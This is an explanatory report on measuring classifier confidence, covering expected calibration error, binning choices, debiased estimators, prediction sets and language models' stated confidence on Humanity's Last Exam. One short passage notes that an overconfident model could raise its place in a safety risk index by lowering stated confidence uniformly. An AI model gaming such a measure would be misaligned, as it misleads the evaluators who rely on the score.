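# Expected calibration error, temperature scaling and prediction sets as measures of model confidence

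## Confidence, calibration and the decision to hand a case over

A classifier is a model that assigns each input a label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam for emails, or one of a thousand kinds of object for photographs. Most classifiers also report their confidence in the chosen label, a number between 0 and 1 that should equal the probability that the label is right but often doesn't. The usual measure of this discrepancy is expected calibration error (ECE), which compares confidence with accuracy on a test sample. The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by one fitted number. Another approach is to replace the single label with a prediction set, a list of labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate.

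A system that can hand cases over needs a rule for when to do so, and that rule usually starts from the model's confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples: a self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its obstacle detector reports low confidence, and a diagnosis network should pass the patient to a doctor when its confidence is low.

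### From raw scores to a confidence

Take a program that reads scans and has three labels to choose from: healthy, benign growth, malignant growth. The last layer of the network produces one raw score per label, called a logit, which can be any real number. Suppose the logits for one scan are 3, 1 and 0. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one, by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

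softmax(z)ₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 23.8, so the softmax values are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The program outputs "healthy" with confidence 0.844.

That arithmetic does not guarantee that 0.844 is a true probability. Doubling every logit, to 6, 2 and 0, leaves the answer as "healthy" but raises the confidence to 0.980. Two networks that differed only in this way would give the same answer on every scan, and so make the same mistakes, but they would report different confidences. At most one of them could have confidences that match its accuracy. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, call softmax values a "heuristic" notion of uncertainty, meaning that they are estimates of each label's probability with no guarantee of accuracy.

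### What "calibrated" means

The test is frequency. A model is calibrated if, of 100 answers it gives at confidence 0.8, about 80 are right, and likewise at every other level. In the formal version that Guo and colleagues use:

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

The probability on the left is defined over the whole population of cases, so no single case can confirm or refute it. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Classifier Calibration*, borrow an explanation from the UK Met Office: a dry day doesn't make a forecast of an 80% chance of rain wrong, but over a long run of days with that forecast, it should rain on about 80% of them. We also can't compute the left side exactly from a finite sample, because confidence is continuous and hardly any two cases share the same value. The average gap between the two sides over the population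 is the true calibration error. ECE only estimates this error, which is why Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, prefer to read the E as "estimated".

This definition covers only the top answer. Silva Filho and colleagues point out that it is much weaker than requiring every softmax value to match the frequency of its label. A model that reads scans could meet the weaker definition and still give poor probabilities for "malignant" whenever that label comes second, which might matter a good deal to a hospital. Still, ECE normally estimates the top-answer version, and "calibrated" has that sense below.

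The reliability diagram is the standard way to plot calibration. It groups test cases into bins by confidence and shows one point for each bin, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical. A calibrated model's points lie along the diagonal, apart from sampling noise. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence and points above it indicate underconfidence. The same model can be overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others.

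Silva Filho and colleagues reprint a 1920 table by Hallenbeck, a weather forecaster, that groups 123 rain forecasts into ten probability bands. It rained after eight of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49%, or 53% of the time, so those forecasts were a little low. Only one forecast was above 90%, and it rained that day. A diagram would show that band as a point at 100%, as prominent as the others even though it rests on a single day. Guo and colleagues warn that the plain diagram doesn't show how many cases each bin holds.

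### Which data, and which scores

Researchers normally split labelled data into three parts. The training set is used to fit the network's weights. The holdout set is kept out of training and used to fit anything added afterwards, such as a temperature or the threshold that decides which labels enter a prediction set. The test set is kept out of both steps and used to calculate the reported results. The sets are separate because a network that has learned its training cases almost perfectly will show high confidence and high accuracy on them, even if it does poorly on new ones. Guo and colleagues also assume that all three parts come from the same distribution, which may no longer be true when a hospital buys a new scanner.

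Many papers call the holdout set the "calibration set", but they use it for two different purposes. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) uses a calibration set to fit a map from the confidence a language model states to a corrected confidence. Angelopoulos and Bates use one (about 500 labelled cases in their example) to fit the threshold for prediction sets. Their procedure doesn't produce corrected probabilities, so the model may be as miscalibrated as it was before. From here on, this report uses "holdout set" for both.

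Two scores evaluate stated probabilities case by case, without bins. The first is the negative log-likelihood, also known as log-loss or cross-entropy. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true label, averaged over cases. For the scan above, the loss is −ln 0.844, or 0.17, if the scan is healthy, and −ln 0.042, or 3.17, if it is malignant. The loss is infinite if the model gave the true label a probability of zero.

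The other is the Brier score, which Brier introduced in a 1950 paper on weather forecasts. It counts the true label as 1 and every other label as 0, and adds up the squared differences from the stated probabilities. For the same scan, the score is 0.04 if the patient is healthy and 1.64 if the growth is malignant. In this version the score runs from 0 to 2. Many authors halve it, and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, divides by the number of labels instead. Brier scores from different papers therefore aren't always comparable.

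Both scores are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities. Suppose there are two labels and the chosen one is right with true probability 0.8. Stating 0.8 gives an expected Brier score of 0.32. Overstating it as 1.0 gives 0.40, and so does understating it as 0.6. (Accuracy is the same in all three cases, so it can't tell them apart.)

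But even the honest forecaster's 0.32 is well above zero, so a proper score measures more than calibration. Silva Filho and colleagues work through an example with ten cases and three labels, where the mean Brier score is 0.71. Of that, 0.19 is calibration loss, which comes from the mismatch between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. The remaining 0.52 is refinement loss, which arises because the model gives identical probabilities to cases with different true labels. A model can therefore improve its Brier score by separating cases better, without improving its calibration.

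Training usually minimises the negative log-likelihood, which may be part of why networks become overconfident. In the earlier example, doubling the logits leaves the answer unchanged but cuts the loss from 0.17 to 0.02 when "healthy" is correct, and raises it from 3.17 to 6.02 when the scan is malignant. Once a network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, such errors are rare in training, so inflating the confidence keeps lowering the loss. Guo and colleagues describe this mechanism for large networks. The network still misclassifies some new cases, so its inflated confidence is too high for them.

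### Reporting, abstaining and escalating

The simplest use of a confidence score is to show it to readers, who then decide how far to trust the answer. Calibration suits this use fairly well, because someone who reads many answers marked 0.8 by a calibrated model will find about four in five of them right, provided the cases come from the same mix as the test set. Readers may not interpret the number that way, however. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) treats people's belief that a model's answer is correct as a second confidence, and measures its calibration separately from the model's.

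A system can also abstain by returning "don't know" whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace the idea back to at least 1970 and distinguish two grounds for abstaining. Ambiguity rejection applies when the labels are hard to tell apart, and novelty rejection applies when the input is unlike anything in the training data. Softmax confidence is better suited to detecting ambiguity than novelty, because the probabilities of the known labels always sum to one, even when none of those labels fits the input.

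*GLiDE* (2026) distinguishes two ways to abstain. The operator can apply a threshold after the model has run and change it at any time, or the model can be trained to output an extra "I don't know" label. An application can use both. Below, "abstain" means abstaining by threshold unless the text mentions the extra label.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe an abstaining system by its coverage, the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk, the error rate among those answers. If the scan reader receives 1,000 scans, answers 700 and gets 21 of those wrong, its coverage is 70% and its selective risk is 3%. Raising the threshold usually lowers both.

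In the literature on prediction sets, however, "coverage" means the share of cases whose set contains the true label. If the scan reader returned a set for each of the 1,000 scans and 950 of the sets held the true label, coverage in this sense would be 95%, even though every scan received a reply. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) combines abstention with prediction sets and uses "coverage" when describing the trade-off with accuracy that abstaining allows. From here on, coverage means only the share of sets that contain the true label. The share of cases a system answers is its answer rate, and the error rate among those cases is its selective error.

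Escalating means passing the case to a person or a stronger model. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) weigh the cost of acting on a wrong answer, c_w, against the labour cost of a human review, c_l. If the answer is right with probability p, acting on it costs (1 − p) × c_w on average, while escalating always costs c_l. The system should therefore escalate when p is below 1 − c_l/c_w. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 0.75.

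That rule takes the human's judgement as correct by definition, but a stronger model can be wrong. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) derives the best rule for this case, which is to escalate when the second model's chance of being right exceeds the first model's by more than the penalty for calling the second model. Suppose both models have a 0.50 chance of being right on a blurred scan, while on a sharp scan with a rare sign the first has a 0.80 chance and the second 0.99. Escalating the blurred scan would not improve accuracy, while escalating the sharp one would gain 19 percentage points. Yet a threshold of 0.7 on the first model's confidence would escalate the blurred scan and keep the sharp one, even if that confidence were perfectly accurate.

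An evaluation can also treat abstaining and escalating as separate options. In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) built simulated healthcare episodes in which a language model must answer, ask for clarification, abstain or escalate. They penalize a missed escalation five times as heavily as an unnecessary one. One episode starts with an ordinary request for a prescription refill. The model should answer if the record is complete, ask for clarification if the dose is missing, and escalate if signs of excess thyroid hormone appear after the request.

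An error in confidence changes the decision to abstain or escalate only when it moves a case across the threshold. With the threshold still at 0.75, a scan whose answer has a true 0.99 chance of being right, reported as 0.90, gets an answer either way, though the gap of 0.09 counts in any average. A scan with a true chance of 0.72, reported as 0.78, has a gap of only 0.06, but the system acts on it when it should have handed it to the radiologist.

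Errors in confidence can also cancel out in an average. Suppose a program assigns confidence 0.8 to 100 scans, half from a new machine and half from an old one. It gets 48 of the new machine's scans right and 32 of the old machine's, for a total of 80 out of 100, so its calibration at this confidence level is perfect. With the threshold at 0.75, the program answers all 100, but it is right on only 64% of the old machine's scans, all of which should have gone to a human.

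## How expected calibration error is computed

ECE condenses a reliability diagram into one number. Guo and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into M bins of equal width. For each bin Bₘ, they take the gap between its accuracy, acc(Bₘ), and its average confidence, conf(Bₘ), and multiply it by the bin's share of the n test cases. ECE is the sum of the results:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

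Suppose the program that reads scans gives only three different confidences on 100 test scans. With ten or 15 bins, each confidence has a bin to itself:

| Confidence | Cases | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 42 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.055 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.080, or 8%. Counting answers gives the same result. A confidence of 0.95 on 50 scans implies 47.5 right answers, and the program got 42, or 5.5 too few. It got 1.5 too few at 0.75 and one too many at 0.55, so it was off by 8 answers in 100. Errors in opposite directions don't cancel between bins, because the formula uses absolute gaps. If they did cancel, the result would be 0.060, the average confidence (0.81) minus the overall accuracy (0.75).

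The population quantity behind the estimate is:

true calibration error = E[ |P(answer is right | confidence = p) − p| ]

Here E is the average over all the confidences the model gives in the population. Guo and colleagues show that, as the test sample grows, ECE approaches an M-term sum that approximates this average. More data alone therefore doesn't remove the error caused by wide bins. On a finite sample ECE is also biased, most noticeably when the model is well calibrated.

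### From two labels to many

Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014) introduced ECE with ten bins in *Binary Classifier Calibration*. They used it again a year later in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, which later authors usually cite. Their classifiers had two labels, positive and negative, and ECE compared the average predicted probability of "positive" in each bin with the share of cases that were positive. A prediction of 0.05 went into the lowest bin, where about 5% of cases should have been positive.

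Guo and colleagues studied networks with up to 1,000 labels and compared only the confidence in the top answer with accuracy. They reported ECE with 15 equal-width bins for 19 combinations of network and dataset. Using 15 bins became customary, although 10 and 20 are also common.

The two versions can give different values even when there are only two labels. Suppose a filter gives 100 emails a 0.1 probability of being spam, and 20 of them are spam. It gives another 100 emails a probability of 0.9, and all of them are spam. In the original version, both bins have a gap of 0.1, so ECE is 0.10. In the top-answer version, the filter has confidence 0.9 in all 200 answers ("not spam" for the first group, "spam" for the second) and gets 180 of them right, so ECE is zero.

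### The choices behind the name

The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap instead of the average, and it is 0.11 for the 100 scans. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses, where the worst gap may matter most. But they found it very sensitive to the binning and less suited to small test sets, since a nearly empty bin can determine the result. One of their networks, which read house numbers from street photographs, had an ECE of 0.44% and an MCE of 19.36%, so the bin with the largest gap held at most about 2.3% of the images.

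Another option is the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which is found by squaring each gap, averaging the squares and taking the root. For the scans it is √(0.5 × 0.11² + 0.3 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.05²), or about 0.085. This is close to the ECE because the three gaps are fairly similar, but a few large gaps would raise the RMS error much more than the ECE. If a model were perfectly calibrated on 90% of cases and off by 0.8 on the rest, its ECE would be 0.08 and its RMS calibration error 0.25.

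*AugMix* (2019), a paper on making image classifiers more robust, notes that the Brier score equals the square of the RMS calibration error plus the refinement loss. For the scans, counting only whether the top answer was right, that is 0.0073 + 0.1782 = 0.1855. Nearly all of this program's Brier score comes from its failure to separate right answers from wrong ones rather than from miscalibration.

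The bins can have equal width or equal mass (the same number of cases in each). Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) point out in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that one or two equal-width bins typically contribute most of the ECE, because networks give most of their answers at high confidence. They also construct an extreme example with 1,000 answers, in which the model is wrong on all 450 answers it gives at confidence 0.52 and right on all 550 it gives at 0.58. With ten equal-width bins, every answer falls between 0.5 and 0.6, where the average confidence is 0.553 and the accuracy is 0.55, so ECE is only 0.003. The average gap is 0.465 when calculated separately at the two confidences. Ten equal-mass bins would mostly separate the two groups and give an ECE of about 0.42. However, an equal-mass bin can cover a very wide range of confidences where cases are sparse.

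Top-answer ECE also ignores every probability except the highest. Suppose the program gives 100 scans the same probabilities, 0.6 for healthy, 0.3 for benign and 0.1 for malignant, and that 60 are healthy, 10 benign and 30 malignant. The ECE is zero, even though malignant growths are three times as common as the program's probabilities imply.

Checking class-wise calibration would reveal this problem, because it tests each label's probabilities separately. Among cases where "malignant" gets 0.1, about 10% should be malignant. Nixon and colleagues propose a static calibration error (SCE), which is the average of the labels' binned errors. For these scans, it is (0 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 3, or about 0.13.

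Full-vector calibration is stricter still. For example, among all cases with softmax values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three labels, the labels must occur in exactly those proportions. This is hard to check on real data because few cases have exactly the same softmax values.

When there are many labels, almost all the softmax values are close to zero, and these values can dominate the average in class-wise measures. Nixon and colleagues therefore also test versions that leave out values below 0.01.

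### How the choices change a ranking

Nixon and colleagues built 32 measures by combining five choices with two options each: the type of bin, whether to use all probabilities or only the top one, whether to pool the labels, whether to drop tiny values, and whether to square the gaps. They applied eight recalibration methods to one network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ranked the methods by each measure.

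The table below gives the ranks of four of the eight methods. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin. The bootstrap version uses resampled data, and the class-by-class version treats each label separately. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. The metrics in the second and third columns of ranks each differ from ECE in one choice, while SCE differs in two.

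| Method | ECE | ECE with squared gaps | ECE with equal-mass bins | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Bootstrap histogram binning | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Isotonic regression | 5 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Class-by-class histogram binning | 6 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

Changing only the bins moves temperature scaling from first place to fifth. Isotonic regression is second with equal-mass bins and last by SCE.

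These ranks come from one network on one dataset, and they don't show how large the differences between methods were, which may have been small. On the same dataset and a similar network, all six methods that Guo and colleagues tested reduced ECE to between 0.54% and 1.08%, so a slight change in the measure could easily reorder them.

A second experiment by Nixon and colleagues used ImageNet, a set of photographs with 1,000 classes. Histogram binning reduced ECE from 0.067 to 0.015, but when they calculated the error for each class and averaged the results, the same method reduced it only from 0.224 to 0.181. Fitting the histogram separately for each class raised ordinary ECE to 0.083 but lowered the class-by-class error further, to 0.156. Separate fitting was therefore worse than no recalibration by ECE, but the best of the three options by the class-by-class measure. Some of the class-by-class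 error is probably noise, since dividing a test set among 1,000 classes leaves few images in each bin.

Nixon and colleagues recommend class-by-class measures with equal-mass bins and squared gaps. They prefer equal-mass bins partly because the resulting rankings of methods depend less on the number of bins. When they varied that number from 10 to 50, the average agreement between rankings was 0.59 with equal-mass bins and 0.37 with equal-width bins, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

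Some recent papers use several measures. *h-calibration* (2025) compares a new recalibration method with 20 older ones on 15 tasks, using ten measures. The new method has the best average on all ten, while the second-best method varies by measure. This is better evidence than the best average ECE alone would be, but all ten measures cover only the top answer.

### The version in *Humanity's Last Exam*

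*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports calibration error as well as accuracy for frontier language models. Each model answers 2,500 difficult academic questions and states its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. Another language model marks the answers. The RMS calibration error is then computed from the stated confidences rather than softmax values.

The bins are equal-mass, meaning that the code sorts the answers by confidence and cuts the list into groups of a fixed size. That size varies between papers that use the same measure. *AugMix* uses 100 predictions per bin, and *AssertBench* (2025), which tests whether language models stand by their own assertions, uses 50. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of proofs in theoretical computer science, follows *Humanity's Last Exam* but sets the size to 40 for its 398 problems.

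When the benchmark came out, every model that Phan and colleagues tested had low accuracy and a very high calibration error. GPT-4o got 2.7% of the questions right with an error of 89%, and o1 got 8.0% right with an error of 83%. Errors have since fallen. A wiki page titled *Humanity's Last Exam* lists results from February 2026, including errors of 46% for Claude Opus 4.6 (34.4% accuracy), 49% for GPT-5 Pro (31.6%) and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (45.9%). On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard in late 2026, the most accurate entry has 54.8% accuracy and an error of 39%, and the second most accurate has 46.5% accuracy and an error of 20%.

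Rising accuracy could explain much of the drop in calibration error, so the lower errors don't necessarily show better self-knowledge. An error of 89% at 2.7% accuracy implies that GPT-4o's average confidence was about 92%. A model with the same average confidence and 54.8% accuracy would be overconfident by about 37 percentage points on average, which is close to the leading entry's error of 39%. The entry with an error of 20% must have had much lower stated confidence, since its accuracy was below the leader's.

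Lower confidence isn't necessarily informative either. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined why o3 had a calibration error of 34%, far below o1's 83%. o3's average confidence was 55%, against 93% for o1, and its accuracy was 20.3%. When they replaced each model's confidences with random numbers from 0 to 100, o3's error was 36%, hardly worse than with its real confidences, and o1's was 45%, roughly half its original error. They also found no strong relation between o3's confidence and its accuracy across ten confidence bins.

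The same model was underconfident on easy questions. On GSM8k, a set of simple maths problems, Han and colleagues found that o3 got 96.7% right with an average confidence of 84% and a calibration error of 24%. Changing the prompt to request an explanation of the confidence score reduced the error to 9%, with almost no change in accuracy, even though the model still didn't give the explanation. A calibration error for stated confidence therefore depends on the prompt as well as on the model and the formula.

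*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the extreme example of a model that answers every question wrongly, states 0% confidence each time, and so has a calibration error of zero. The Risk Index described in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* averages scores from six tests, one of which measures miscalibration on *Humanity's Last Exam*. An overconfident model could improve its place in that index by stating lower confidence on every question, even if its confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

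## Why the value changes with the bins, and which estimators do better

The choice of bins can introduce two opposite errors into ECE. Wide bins can make the value too low, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. Narrow bins tend to make it too high, because each bin holds few cases, so its measured accuracy depends partly on chance. Several proposed estimators reduce one or both errors, and most of them assume something about how accuracy varies with confidence.

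### Wide bins hide error

Suppose the program that reads scans gives 100 answers at confidence 0.82, of which 92 are right, and 100 at confidence 0.98, of which 88 are right. With ten equal-width bins, the two groups fall in different bins, each with a gap of 0.10 between confidence and accuracy, so ECE is 0.10. With five bins, both groups fall in the bin from 0.8 to 1.0, where the average confidence is 0.90 and 180 of the 200 answers are right, so ECE is zero. But a hospital that set its threshold at 0.9 would still keep the less accurate group and send the other to a radiologist.

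Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that binning can lower the population value of the calibration error but never raise it. At each confidence level, the gap (accuracy minus confidence) is positive where the model is underconfident and negative where it is overconfident. The true calibration error averages the absolute values of these gaps, while the binned version averages the signed gaps within each bin and then takes the absolute value. The result follows because the absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values (a case of Jensen's inequality). The same holds for the RMS calibration error.

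By a similar argument, splitting bins can raise ECE or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it, even on a finite sample. This is what happens when ten equal-width bins become 20, because every bin is cut in half. Going from ten to 15 moves the edges instead, so ECE can change in either direction.

Kumar and colleagues show how much error binning can hide by constructing a model with a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49. All its confidences lie between 0.49 and 0.51. For any set of bins, however narrow, they arrange the labels so that the model is always right in the lower part of each bin and always wrong in the upper part. They place the split so that each bin's accuracy equals its average confidence, which makes the binned error zero. But at any single confidence the accuracy is either 0 or 1, so it differs from the confidence by at least 0.49.

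Real networks are unlikely to alternate like this between always right and always wrong. The trouble is that test data alone can't rule it out. Someone who finds no gap in any bin still has to assume that accuracy changes smoothly between one confidence and the next. Kumar and colleagues conclude that no finite number of bins can measure the true calibration error of a model with continuous confidences, and that includes models corrected by temperature scaling. (The coverage of prediction sets is easier to check, because it is a simple proportion and needs no bins.)

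### Narrow bins add noise

Now suppose the program is perfectly calibrated and gives 100 answers at confidence 0.8. About 80 of them will be right, but often not exactly 80. If 84 are right, the gap is 0.04, and if 77 are right, it is 0.03. For a bin with n cases at confidence p, the expected size of the gap is approximately:

√(2p(1 − p) / (πn))

This is the standard deviation of the observed accuracy, √(p(1 − p)/n), times √(2/π), or about 0.80. The second factor is the average distance of a normally distributed quantity from its mean, in standard deviations. For p = 0.8 and n = 100, the result is 0.032. If all the bins are like this one, the program's ECE will also be about 0.032, even though its true calibration error is zero.

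The table gives the expected gap for a perfectly calibrated model at three levels of confidence:

| Cases in the bin | Confidence 0.6 | Confidence 0.8 | Confidence 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.078 | 0.064 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 0.039 | 0.032 | 0.017 |
| 400 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.009 |
| 1,600 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.004 |

Halving the noise takes four times as many cases per bin. On a fixed test set, doubling the number of bins raises the noise by about 41%. With one case per bin, the program would have a gap of 0.2 on every right answer and 0.8 on every wrong one, and its ECE would be about 0.32. The noise is also smaller at high confidence, so a very accurate model may have a lower ECE than a weaker one partly for that reason.

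Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, analyze the two errors together for binary classifiers. On average, ECE is at least as high as the population value for the same bins, and that population value is at most as high as the true calibration error. ECE can therefore be higher or lower than the true calibration error.

### Why the best number of bins grows so slowly

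Futami and Fujisawa also calculate an upper limit for each error. They assume that accuracy changes by at most L times any change in confidence. With B equal-width bins and n test cases, cancellation causes an error of at most (1 + L)/B, and noise causes an average error of at most √(2B ln 2 / n). More bins reduce the cancellation but add noise. The sum of the two limits is smallest when B is proportional to the cube root of n.

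The cube root comes from what it takes to halve both errors. Halving the cancellation takes twice as many bins. Halving the noise means cutting B/n to a quarter, and since B has doubled, n must be eight times as large. So if ten bins are best for 1,000 test cases, 20 are best for 8,000 and 40 for 64,000, and each eightfold increase in data only halves the total error.

The cube-root rule doesn't give the best number of bins for a particular test set, because L is unknown and the limits are loose. With L = 1 and 10,000 cases, the sum of the limits is smallest at about 49 bins, where it still allows an error of up to 0.12, more than many published ECEs. But the rule is a reason not to use 15 bins for every test set, since the best number for 50,000 cases is between four and five times the best number for 500.

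### How far off the standard estimate is

Kumar and colleagues tested the effect of binning on an ImageNet classifier with 64.3% accuracy. They used 20,000 images to recalibrate it with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the model's scores, and another 5,000 to place equal-mass bins. On the remaining 25,000 images, the RMS calibration error was about 0.02 with 15 bins. It rose as they added bins, and they conclude that the true error is at least twice the 15-bin figure. Ordinary ECE on ImageNet also rose with more bins, whether they were equal-width or equal-mass. On CIFAR-10, with 8,000 test images and a more accurate network, the results for ordinary ECE were inconclusive.

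Noise also rises with the number of bins, so an increase like this isn't proof of hidden error. With the 25,000 images split into 100 bins of 250, a perfectly calibrated model would still have an RMS calibration error of about 0.025 at confidence 0.8 without a correction for noise.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, got around this problem by simulating models whose true error they knew. For each of ten image classifiers, they fitted a smooth distribution to the confidences and a smooth curve to the accuracy at each confidence, then drew artificial test sets from these fits. An estimator's bias is its average over 1,000 such sets minus the known true error. They used the RMS version of calibration error throughout. The standard estimate was too low in some settings and too high in others, depending on the number of bins and the number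 of cases. It overstated the error most for perfectly calibrated models, which is a problem for research on recalibration because those are the models researchers are trying to produce.

The bias can also lead people to pick the wrong recalibration method. For each of the ten classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues chose between histogram binning, isotonic regression and temperature scaling by the lowest estimated error, then checked the choice against the fitted curves. Choosing by standard ECE gave the right method for three classifiers, no better than chance, while choosing by their own estimator, the monotonic sweep, gave it for seven. The sample is small, though, and the fitted curves all rise with confidence, which favours the monotonic sweep because it assumes such a rise.

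ECE can also change with the bins when a language model states its confidence as a number. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2, for a confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-5.2 used only 21 of the 101 possible values. It gave "95" 42.1% of the time, and its three most common values made up 85.3% of its answers. On 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, its ECE was 0.082 with ten equal-width bins, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20. Dai and Wang put the difference between ten and 20 bins at up to about 13%, but the values they list show a rise of 24%. With ten equal-mass bins, the same answers gave an ECE of 0.051.

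When many confidences are round numbers, the position of the bin edges also matters. With ten equal-width bins, a confidence of exactly 0.90 is on the edge between two bins. Futami and Fujisawa put it in the lower bin, while Kängsepp and colleagues put it in the upper one. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 0.90, of which 98 are right, and 100 at 0.95, of which 87 are right. If 0.90 belongs to the lower bin, the two groups are in separate bins and ECE is 0.08. If it belongs to the upper bin, the groups share a bin, their errors cancel, and ECE is zero.

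In one respect, though, a model like GPT-5.2 is easier to assess than a network with continuous confidences, because it uses so few values that each can have its own bin. Overconfidence at one value then can't cancel underconfidence at another, and the only remaining error in the estimate is noise, mostly from the bins for rarely used values. Dai and Wang suggest changing the question put to the model instead. When they asked GPT-5.2 for a number from 0 to 20, equal-width and equal-mass bins gave similar results, 0.054 and 0.048.

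### Estimators that keep the bins

The easiest improvement is to switch to equal-mass bins, as Nixon and colleagues recommend. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, equal-mass bins had less bias than equal-width bins on all three datasets, for each of the three binned estimators tested. With an accurate network, equal-width bins put most cases in the top bin, where errors can cancel, and only a few in the lower bins, where the observed accuracy is mostly noise. The advantage was smaller on ImageNet, where confidences are more spread out. Equal-mass bins need no assumption about the accuracy curve, but they reduce the two errors without eliminating them.

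The debiased estimator, which meteorologists proposed in 2012, tackles the noise directly. It works with squared gaps and subtracts from each the amount that chance alone would be expected to add. For a bin with n cases, the corrected value is:

(accuracy − confidence)² − accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / (n − 1)

If 84 of 100 answers at confidence 0.8 are right, the squared gap is 0.0016 and the correction is 0.00136, which leaves 0.00024. If exactly 80 are right, the squared gap is zero and the corrected value is −0.0016. For a perfectly calibrated model, the positive and negative values average to about zero over many bins.

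Kumar and colleagues prove that this correction reduces the number of test cases needed to estimate the squared error to within half its value. The number is proportional to the number of bins B for the uncorrected method and to √B for the debiased one, ignoring a logarithmic factor in both. With 100 bins, that is a tenfold difference if the constants are similar. The method assumes that the test cases are independent. It estimates the squared error, whose root is the RMS calibration error, and Kumar and colleagues offer only a heuristic version for ordinary ECE. It also does not correct for cancellation, so on the 200 scans with five bins it would still detect no error.

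Roelofs and colleagues introduced the monotonic sweep, which chooses the number of bins from the data. It starts with two equal-mass bins, ordered by confidence, and adds one at a time until accuracy falls from one bin to the next. It then goes back to the previous number of bins. The method assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises, so it treats any fall as noise caused by bins that are too narrow. They defend this assumption with a theoretical argument about models trained to maximise likelihood on unlimited data.

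Where that assumption fails, the sweep can miss all of the calibration error. With two bins, accuracy on the 200 scans falls from 0.92 to 0.88, so the sweep goes back to a single bin and reports an error of zero. The assumption is also doubtful for stated confidences such as o3's on *Humanity's Last Exam*.

For the simulated image classifiers, where accuracy did rise with confidence, the sweep's average bias was about 31% smaller than the debiased estimator's. For perfectly calibrated models, the debiased estimator was better. The choice between them therefore depends on how miscalibrated the model is, which the user doesn't yet know but can often reasonably guess. A raw network is probably miscalibrated, which favours the sweep, while one that has just been recalibrated may be close to calibrated, which favours the debiased estimator. Both beat standard ECE in either case.

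Changing the model can also make its calibration error measurable. Kumar and colleagues fit a smooth recalibration curve, sort its outputs into B equal-mass bins, and replace each output with the average in its bin. The resulting model has only B different confidences, so overconfidence at one confidence can't cancel underconfidence at another within the same bin. Histogram binning also gives each bin a single confidence, but it uses observed accuracies, which are noisier than averages of fitted values. With 1,000 cases for recalibration and 100 bins per class on CIFAR-10, the new method's calibration error was 35% lower than that of histogram binning. The method loses some detail because cases with different confidences now share one value, and this can raise the Brier score.

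### Estimators that replace the bins

Kängsepp and colleagues show that computing ECE amounts to fitting a curve to the test data. Within each bin, the curve is a line with slope one, placed to minimize the squared error against the right and wrong answers. The curve can jump between bins. ECE is the average distance between this curve and the diagonal.

One alternative is to choose the number of bins by cross-validation, which means fitting the curve on part of the test set and keeping the number of bins that best predicts the rest. Another is to fit a different kind of curve, such as isotonic regression or one of two simple formulas, which in their experiments usually came closer to the true accuracy curve than standard bins did. The basic trade-off remains, because making a curve rigid enough to ignore the noise can also make it miss real errors.

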